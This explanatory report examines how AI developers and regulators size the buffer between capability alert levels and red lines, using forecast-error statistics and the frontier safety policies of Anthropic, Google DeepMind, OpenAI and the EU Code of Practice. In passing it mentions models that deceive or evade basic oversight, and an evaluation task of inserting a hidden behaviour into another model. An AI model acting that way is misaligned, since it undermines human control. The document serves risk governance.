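# Sizing the buffer between AI capability alerts and red lines

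## What is a buffer between an alert level and a red line?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as carrying out a large cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Several of these companies have committed not to reach certain levels of ability, called red lines, without specified safeguards. Forecasts and tests of a model's abilities can both be wrong, so a developer that means to stay below a red line has to raise the alarm at a lower level, called an alert level. The buffer is the distance between the two. A developer with a narrow buffer may train past the red line before anyone notices, but one with a wide buffer will halt or delay models that would never have reached the line.

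### Red lines and the tests behind them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has the skills to cause serious harm, either through human misuse or by acting against its developer's intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model tends to use its skills harmfully. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons and the ability to build new AI systems. In a typical cyber evaluation, testers ask the model to break into practice servers and count how often it succeeds.

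The result matters only if somebody has decided in advance what score is too high. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat severe risks as intolerable unless mitigated. Such a threshold can be based on the computation used to train a model, on what the model can do, or on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes estimated harm as the most principled basis, but recommends that companies rely mainly on capabilities for now, because estimates of harm are still highly unreliable and training computation is only a very rough guide to risk. The red lines that need a buffer are therefore usually defined by capability.

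A red line is usually defined in words. One of the levels in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. No test measures that ability directly, so evaluators need a proxy. In a cyber example from *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the threshold becomes the ability to write code that spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using benchmark scores as indicators of capability and linking them to expected harm through explicit models of how harm comes about.

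One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) remarked that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. A developer can meet its numerical target exactly and still have set the number in the wrong place. A buffer measured from that number does not correct for this error unless the developer deliberately adds an allowance for it.

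### Why a developer cannot simply stop at the line

Developers choose the data, method and amount of computation used to train a model, but they do not choose its abilities one by one. Shevlane and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have tended to show new capabilities that were hard to forecast, including harmful ones their developers never intended. Forecasts may therefore not be precise enough for a developer to plan to train a model up to 69 points on some test and no further.

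A low test score may reflect the test as much as the model. A model's performance depends on the tools it has, the time it is allowed, the wording of its instructions and the software around it (the "scaffolding"). *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models that fail a task without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers supply them. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can be made to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore states that evaluations can show when a model has reached a threshold only if elicitation is sufficient.

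Evaluators can narrow the gap between a model's measured and actual capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions testing versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, giving models tools, and making small modifications to their weights. But it is hard to know when the gap has closed. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. Some developers have ended up reporting that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, which is different from detecting them.

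The buffer also has to cover the time between tests. A thorough evaluation takes staff and computing power, so developers run one at intervals while training continues. A model may be well below the red line at one test and above it by the next, even if both tests are perfectly accurate.

These difficulties have led several groups to propose a second, lower line. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting in Venice, where Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met to work out how to enforce red lines from an earlier meeting in Beijing. Their statement called for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the statement's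 three main recommendations in full.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards AI-45° Law* that AI capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. Their red lines lie in the lower right of the chart, where capability is far ahead of safety. The alert level is a "yellow line" of early-warning thresholds, which signals that a system is approaching that region. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous assurance and stronger safety protocols. This definition sets out the principle of a buffer but doesn't specify how large the gap between the two lines should be.

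Applying the principle did not give the size of the buffer either. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used yellow and red lines to sort 18 language models into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. In that scheme, a red line is an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. Because these are different kinds of thing, a developer cannot subtract one from the other to get a buffer without first placing both lines on one scale.

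### Alerts from forecasts and alerts from tests

A developer can compare two quite different numbers with its alert level.

One kind of alert is a forecast. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that before a large training run, developers should evaluate weaker models, from previous runs and from the small experiments that lead up to the new one, and use the results to predict how the planned model will perform. If the prediction reaches the alert level, the developer can respond before spending most of the money, by delaying the run, changing the training method or training a smaller model. It can also update the forecast during the run. OpenAI's rules include this kind of alert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from them that covers models which have reached the company's "Critical" level "or are forecasted to reach" it.

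The other number is a test result from a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model. Evaluators test the model directly, so they don't have to extrapolate from smaller ones. But the result describes the checkpoint on the day of the test, and the model keeps improving afterwards.

The same score can therefore call for different buffers, depending on whether it is a forecast or a measurement. Suppose the red line is at 70 points on a 100-point test. A forecast that the finished model will score 62 already accounts for the rest of training, so the main danger is that the forecast is too low, and the buffer has to cover that error. If a checkpoint scores 62 halfway through training, the buffer has to cover growth until the next test. Both buffers also have to allow for the elicitation gap, because any capability the test fails to draw out is missing from the forecast as well as from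 the measured score.

An alert also counts as a miss if it comes too late. If one checkpoint scores 58 and the next scores 73, the second test has correctly detected a dangerous model, but the developer has already broken its commitment.

### Test points, effective compute and time

Developers and researchers can state a buffer in three units. Test points are the obvious choice for forecast error, since that is how the error appears: the model scored 68 and the forecast was 63, so the error was +5. (The error is the measured result minus the forecast, and a positive error means the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction.)

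Measuring the buffer in effective compute suits the people who schedule training. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts that amount for better methods. If a new technique achieves the same result with half the calculation, a training run of a given size that uses it counts double. This puts models on one scale even when their developers trained them differently. Measuring the buffer in time suits the people preparing the safeguards, because a security team needs to know how many weeks it has more than how many points.

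The 2024 version of Google's framework used two of these units. Google said it would design its early-warning tests so that a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after the main run. The two figures cover different ways a model can improve, so sixfold growth does not necessarily take three months.

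A developer needs a growth rate to convert one unit into another. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4 points to the test score, and effective compute doubles every two months, a 10-point buffer equals 2.5 doublings, or about 5.7 times the effective compute, and lasts five months. If progress speeds up so that effective compute doubles every month, the buffer is still 10 points, or 2.5 doublings, but lasts only two and a half months. A security team that had planned on five months would not be ready in time, even though the alert level and the red line had not moved.

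The points gained per doubling can change too. Test scores often climb slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few questions are left to get right. Going from 60 to 70 points may take much less compute than going from 50 to 60. So a conversion holds only for the range of scores and the period in which the growth rate was measured.

### Misses and false alarms

Each decision about whether to raise an alert has one of four outcomes:

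| | The model reaches the red line | The model stays below the red line |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert in time** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert in time** | Miss | Correct silence |

"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name for an alert about a model that never reaches the red line. If the alert level is 60 and the model scores 66, the alert has worked as intended by warning that the line is near. But the developer has still spent resources on responding, and those have to be counted.

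To see how the alert level affects these outcomes, suppose a developer has a red line at 70 and has made eight forecasts. The forecast errors average zero, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around the average, is 5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, between −5 and +5, and about 95% fall within two, between −10 and +10.

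For safety only one side of the curve matters. A model that scores 5 points less than the forecast is no threat to the red line. Roughly 32% of errors are larger than 5 points in one direction or the other, and half of those, 16%, are in the dangerous direction. This 16% is a one-sided probability. It means that if the forecast is 65, the finished model has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 70. With a forecast of 60 the chance drops to 2.3%, and with a forecast just under 70 it is close to 50%. (Eight forecasts are too few to establish that the true standard deviation is 5, so a careful developer would want somewhat more room than these figures suggest.)

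Now suppose the developer plans 400 training runs, with forecasts of 57, 62, 67 and 72 points for 100 runs each. No company trains that many frontier models, but the large number makes it possible to count outcomes. The expected results, rounded to whole runs, are:

| Alert level | Buffer | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 points | 66 | 34 | 33 | 267 |
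| 65 | 5 points | 93 | 107 | 6 | 194 |
| 60 | 10 points | 98 | 202 | fewer than 1 | 100 |
| 55 | 15 points | 99 | 301 | 0 | 0 |

With no buffer, the developer misses a third of the roughly 99 models that reach the red line. A buffer of 5 points prevents 27 of those misses and adds 73 false alarms, or between two and three false alarms for each miss prevented. The next 5 points prevent between five and six misses and add about 95 false alarms, or 17 for each miss prevented. The last 5 points prevent half a miss on average and add another 100 false alarms. By then every run sets off the alert, so it is no longer informative.

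Whether preventing one miss justifies 17 false alarms depends on how much harm each does, and people in the field disagree about that. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" and would err on the side of safety when data are scarce. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that red lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. An alert level that forces a halt well below the red line has much the same effect.

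Moving the alert level reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better forecasts reduce both. If the same developer halved the standard deviation of its forecast errors to 2.5 points and kept the alert level at 70, expected misses would fall from 33 to 12 and expected false alarms from 34 to 21.

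## What buffers do AI developers and regulators use?

Anthropic once set its buffer at a sixfold increase in effective compute, but its current policy gives no number. Google's rules call for a safety buffer but don't specify its size. OpenAI and the European Union rely on judgement about each model instead of a fixed distance, although the EU's rules list the uncertainties that a company must consider.

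### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) described its buffer in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outpaced the security measures in place. The start of ASL-3 was therefore a red line until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

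Anthropic gave several reasons why it might overshoot the capability level that worried it. It trains models in discrete sizes, testing a model partway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow because they often require fine-tuning. It therefore designed its tests to trigger below that level and committed to running them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the test interval, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. If a model was just under the alert level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next and still leave a factor of 1.5 in the buffer. Better tools and fine-tuning can also improve a model without more compute, so Anthropic added a round of tests every three months.

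Anthropic then had to turn its sixfold buffer into a pass mark. To test autonomy, it listed five placeholder tasks, such as inserting a hidden behaviour into another company's language model, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alert. Anthropic wrote that it chose "a conservative 50% threshold" to implement the buffer, but it didn't show that a model at 50% was a factor of six short of the red line. Elsewhere in the same document, it defined the red line for autonomy as a 50% success rate on the same tasks. The alert and the red line were therefore set at the same number, and any buffer came from the tasks being easier than the dangerous abilities they represented.

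A test this small can also miss a model that meets the standard. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task. Anthropic wanted to count that as a pass, because it expected such a model to be easy to improve. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The alert requires passes on three of the five tasks, and the chance of three or more is about 77%, so a model that met the standard on all five would still fail to trigger the alert in nearly one round of tests out of four. Anthropic planned to replace the tasks, and a longer list would make such misses rarer.

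When an alert fired, Anthropic would first check whether it already had the ASL-3 security measures. If it did, it would activate them and carry on training. If not, it would pause training and investigate. Its next step depended on the finding:

| What Anthropic finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The test was "overly conservative" and the model is not close to ASL-3 | Writes new tests and updates the policy before training resumes |
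| The model is close to ASL-3 | Keeps training paused until it has defined the next safety level and put the safeguards in place |
| The model passed ASL-3 during training | Locks down access to the model's weights, considers deleting them, and revises the policy after a review |
| A model already in use can pass the tests after all | Stops deployment to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks |

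Anthropic's policy defined a test as "overly conservative" if it created a buffer of more than sixfold. Changing the policy required the approval of the board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These rules meant that a team under pressure to finish a model could not simply dismiss its own alert. But to apply the definition, staff had to estimate how far a model was below a capability that no model had yet shown, and Anthropic later conceded that it could not do this with confidence.

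### From a number to a burden of proof

In its 2024 report on the evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic used the term "yellow line" for tests that trigger before the red line. In October 2024 it published a review of its first year under the policy, which is available on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said in the review that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain, and had not explicitly designed the tests there to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

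The same review listed other shortcomings. One round of tests finished three days late, which matters little. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before it answers. This could matter more because it widens the elicitation gap, though Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

The policy that took effect that month dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations is "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the size of the buffer. That is a good reason to distrust the sixfold figure but a weaker reason to have no figure, since a developer that cannot tell how large a buffer it needs could also choose a larger one.

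Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It had found that quarterly deadlines led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The change probably improved individual tests. But a longer interval gives a model more time to improve between tests, and Anthropic introduced it in the same revision that removed the stated buffer.

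A burden of proof took the place of the number. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation was enough. Staff then had to make a positive case that the model was sufficiently far below the red line. The case had four parts:

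- an account of the most likely and most serious ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- evidence that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out
- an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next full round of testing

If staff could not show that the model had not crossed the line, Anthropic would act as though it had. It would upgrade the safeguards and check that the model did not also need the next level of safeguards.

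This rule can create a buffer without anyone measuring it. A developer has to respond once it can no longer show that a model is below the red line, which will often happen before the model reaches it. The size of the buffer depends on the evidence. If the red line is at 70, a developer with precise tests might be able to show that a model at 66 is safely below it, while a developer with poor tests might be unable to show this even for a model at 50. Anthropic expected that there could be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

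The drawback of this flexibility is that "sufficiently far" is a matter of judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) made that judgement. The board no longer approved the tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for that to be practical. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer could also leave the alert level unchanged and limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

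In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The 2024 revision had also turned a red line into an alert level for a higher one. In 2023, a model that passed half of a set of two-to-eight-hour tasks required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later decided that this level of autonomy did not require them and made it a "checkpoint". Anthropic believed that a model unable to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks could not have reached its thresholds for automating AI research. Once a model could do them, the company would start testing for those thresholds directly and aim to be close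 to ASL-3 security.

### What remains in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 as version 3.0, which it presented partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It revised the policy four more times by July. The main text of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, contains neither a numerical buffer nor the fourfold trigger for tests. Only the changelog mentions the sixfold buffer, as a former part of the policy.

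Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models it has released to the public and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It sets out the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These reporting deadlines limit how long the public may wait for information, but not how much a model may improve in the meantime.

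The policy still includes capability thresholds, but the full safeguards attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, reaching a threshold does not automatically stop training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risks from other companies' models.

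A buffer might also return to the policy through new thresholds that would in effect be alert levels. Alongside its threshold for automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

A buffer can change when a company edits the red line, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic compared the rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI made a significant contribution. Suppose that rate was 10 points a year, that unaided progress has since slowed to 5, and that AI brings it back up to 10. This counts as a doubling under the April wording but not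 under the July wording. Anthropic made the change because a steady overall rate gives little cause to expect runaway acceleration. Even so, the edit moves the red line further away without any change in the models, and any buffer measured from the old line would look wider.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the rewrite's Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

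### Google DeepMind's adjustable alert

In its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It did not specify the size of the buffer, saying only that it should be "adequate". Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, an "alert threshold" should flag that a model may reach a critical capability level, Google's term for a red line, before the company's next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. The passage that sets out this rule gives no size for the buffer in compute, months or points.

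The definition implies that the buffer should be at least as large as the gain a model might make before the next full assessment. If a model might gain 8 points in that time, an alert threshold 5 points below the red line is too high. But the time between assessments varies. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Staff run lighter checks after rounds of further training to find out whether it has. The time the buffer must cover therefore depends on how quickly the models improve and how well the lighter checks detect the improvement. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

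When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, consulting outside experts as needed. Most plans focus on security measures and limits on how people can use the model. But if Google decides the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

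There are good reasons to allow this. A test may turn out to be much easier than the dangerous activity it represents, so a high score means less than the company had thought. But it could also gradually use up a buffer. Suppose a developer has an alert level of 60 and a red line at 70, and a model scores 62. Further tests confirm that the model is below the red line, as most models at 62 would be. If the developer then raises the alert level to 65, it halves its buffer without having learned anything new about its forecast errors. In the earlier example of 400 training runs, that change increased the expected number of misses from fewer than one to 6. Most revisions are likely to be upwards, because a company has most reason to re-examine an alert level when it has just been inconvenient. Google can also tighten its thresholds when progress speeds up, but only if someone decides to review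 them.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and cover significant rather than severe harm. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another applies to models that may be able to understand their situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google periodically assesses the risks of models at that level, including the risks of using them inside the company. Each tracked level is a red line for less serious harm, with its own safeguards, rather than an alert threshold. Google uses early-warning tests to see how close a model is to it. Tracked levels could still reduce the harm from a missed alert, because the model might already have some protections in place.

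It is hard to set a buffer below Google's first critical level for accelerating AI research. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, so evidence of a crossing appears only after the acceleration has begun. An alert would have to use something measurable earlier, such as how much time a model saves the company's own researchers. Google says it may use information about its own research progress to judge whether it is near this level.

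### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for these capabilities and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score at which the model may have reached a given level. If a model reaches the threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the case and can call for more thorough tests. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

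An indicative threshold is a sign that a model may already have reached the red line, so the threshold does not have to sit any particular distance below that line. If a developer set it at exactly the score that matched the red line, there would be no buffer. OpenAI creates a buffer in a different way, through precautionary classification, which lets it treat a model as High without definitive evidence that the model has reached that level. Anthropic's burden of proof has a similar effect. Both companies can apply safeguards early because of doubt, and the size of the buffer depends on how much doubt their decision-makers will tolerate.

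### The European Union's safety margin

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code agree to define measurable levels of risk, usually based on capabilities, and to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable.

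Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk and to reflect three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk.** A model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- **The safeguards.** Attackers may find ways to get around them or switch them off.

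The phrase about historical accuracy connects the buffer to a company's own past forecasting errors. If a developer had made eight forecasts and their errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, it would have to consider that spread when setting its margin. A developer that had never compared its forecasts with its results would need some other justification. The Code doesn't provide a formula or a minimum size. Each company chooses its own method and has to justify it in the safety framework it gives to the EU's AI Office.

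If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the company has to act. It can withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The second condition matters for a buffer because it requires a response before the risk becomes unacceptable.

Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. If signatories keep these estimates and compare them with what happens, they will gradually build the record of accuracy that Measure 4.1 refers to.

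The Code also allows companies to use combined forecasts produced with other providers, and the taskforce of signatories discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026. Pooling could ease the shortage of data, since five developers with eight past forecasts each would have 40 errors to study between them. Those errors would teach them less than 40 independent errors would, because one unexpected technical advance could make all five developers' forecasts too low at once.

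### Who has explained the number?

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a simpler rule of keeping a model's dangerous capabilities well below expert level. This rule is practical because testers can give human experts the same questions and compare their scores with the model's. But "well below" does not specify how many points below. Expert performance may also be the wrong reference for some risks, because several red lines are defined by how much a model helps beginners, and a model that falls short of an expert virologist could still help a beginner.

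Anthropic came closest to publishing a derivation of its buffer in its 2023 policy. The company explained why the buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests, but not why it should be sixfold rather than fivefold or tenfold. The difference between four and six had to cover growth during testing, errors in the tests and any capability that testers failed to draw out, but Anthropic did not estimate any of these separately. Google has asked for an adequate buffer without giving a number. The EU Code gives no number either, but it requires each signatory to justify the margin it chooses.

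## How large are the errors of capability forecasts?

Researchers compared six methods of forecasting AI test scores with the results of later models and found typical errors ranging from 8 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the forecasts were made only two months ahead, and the tests measured general abilities rather than dangerous ones. A developer may forecast its own models more accurately, but its past errors may not show the elicitation gap, because that gap can lower both the forecast and the measured result.

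### Forecasts checked against later models

In a backtest, researchers fit a forecasting method only to older models, then compare its predictions for newer models with their real scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 language models and six tests of general abilities such as mathematics, science knowledge and following instructions. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that outscored every earlier model or, when the forecast used training compute, every model trained with less compute.

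Some methods predicted a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted the model's general ability and then used that to predict the score. One measure of general ability was Elo, a rating from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was a single number summarising a model's results across several benchmarks. The typical errors, in points on a 100-point scale, were:

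| Forecast made from | Directly | Through Elo | Through the summary number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. If the errors average zero, the root-mean-square error equals their standard deviation, so even the best method was less accurate than the developer in the running example, whose standard deviation is 5 points. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a model forecast to score 60 has a 2.3% chance of reaching the red line at 70 when the standard deviation is 5, an 11% chance when it is 8.2, and a 31% chance when it is 19.7. Squaring the errors removes their signs, so the table doesn't show whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low.

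The figures are also uncertain, because few models count as frontier models. A developer forecasting before a long training run may have to look much further ahead than two months.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a larger backtest on models whose weights are public. They predicted the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of compute should not exceed. This is more useful for sizing a buffer than a typical score, since the danger comes from the strongest model that amount of compute could produce. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded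 it, so the forecast erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating capability.

The result is encouraging, but it shows only how many models crossed the boundary, not how many points they crossed it by. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. A developer training its largest model so far has to extrapolate beyond that range.

### One test is harder to predict than an average

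Developers can also forecast from small models that they train for the purpose. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicts a model's average error rate over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The prediction was within 0.05% of the true error rate for one model and within 3.6% for another. These are relative errors, so if the true error rate was 50%, a 3.6% miss would be 1.8 percentage points.

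Averages are easier to predict than single tests because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that he could predict the combined score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from the 2024 small-model experiments and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse as models improved, or stayed flat before rising sharply. A sharp rise is the worst case for a buffer because it can't be foreseen from the small models' scores.

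Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their trends and did not calculate errors in points, so nobody can turn the 39% directly into a margin. A task's predictability can also vary between research projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in another, even though both trained models on the same text.

A red line usually rests on a few tests of one ability, so averaging across tests does little to reduce a developer's forecast error. Keeping training methods stable can make forecasts somewhat more accurate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that a model's accuracy at predicting text corresponds to its capability as long as the data in the main stage of training stays the same. However, developers often change that data between models, and later stages of training can add further abilities.

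### Where the error comes from

The total error has several parts, and only some of them are as likely to be positive as negative:

| Part of the error | Cause | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the trend | Models built with similar resources still differ | Either way |
| Uncertainty in the trend | Few past models, a badly chosen curve or a change in the rate of progress | Either way, but recent changes have made forecasts too low |
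| Sampling error | A test has a limited number of tasks | Either way |
| Elicitation gap | Testers do not draw out everything a model can do | Capability looks too low |
| Improvement after the test | Better tools or further training | Capability looks too low |

Pimpale and colleagues came close to measuring scatter on its own by taking the newer models' general ability as known and predicting only their scores on each benchmark. The typical error was 6.8 points when the summary number was used to measure ability and 8.0 when Elo was used. These figures cover all the models, not only those at the frontier. They also include some sampling error and some error in the fitted curve, so the scatter itself must be somewhat smaller.

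Uncertainty in the trend grows as forecasts extend further ahead. Pimpale and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by refitting their method to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They expected AI systems to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by about March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, they had scores from only eight models. They expected expert-level results around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. More data would help. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, and its intervals narrow as the number of known results on a benchmark rises from 5 to 20.

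Resampling doesn't reveal whether the researchers chose the right kind of curve. METR, a research non-profit, fits an exponential trend to models' "50% time horizons". A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same data and finds a plateau plausible. METR rejects that kind of curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because growth in the horizons shows no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR has the better case on the data so far, but its argument also means that past results would give little warning of a real plateau.

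### When the trend changes

AI cyber capability has outpaced two trends estimated by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI measures how long a cybersecurity task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends.

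Over a year, the first doubling time implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9. If the February rate had held, a one-year forecast made in November would have been too low by about half, even before the two new models appeared.

AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Yet its estimate from three months earlier was far outside that range, and the next two models departed from the trend altogether. This kind of check can't show whether future models will follow the trend, and a developer that based its buffer on the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months would have made it too narrow.

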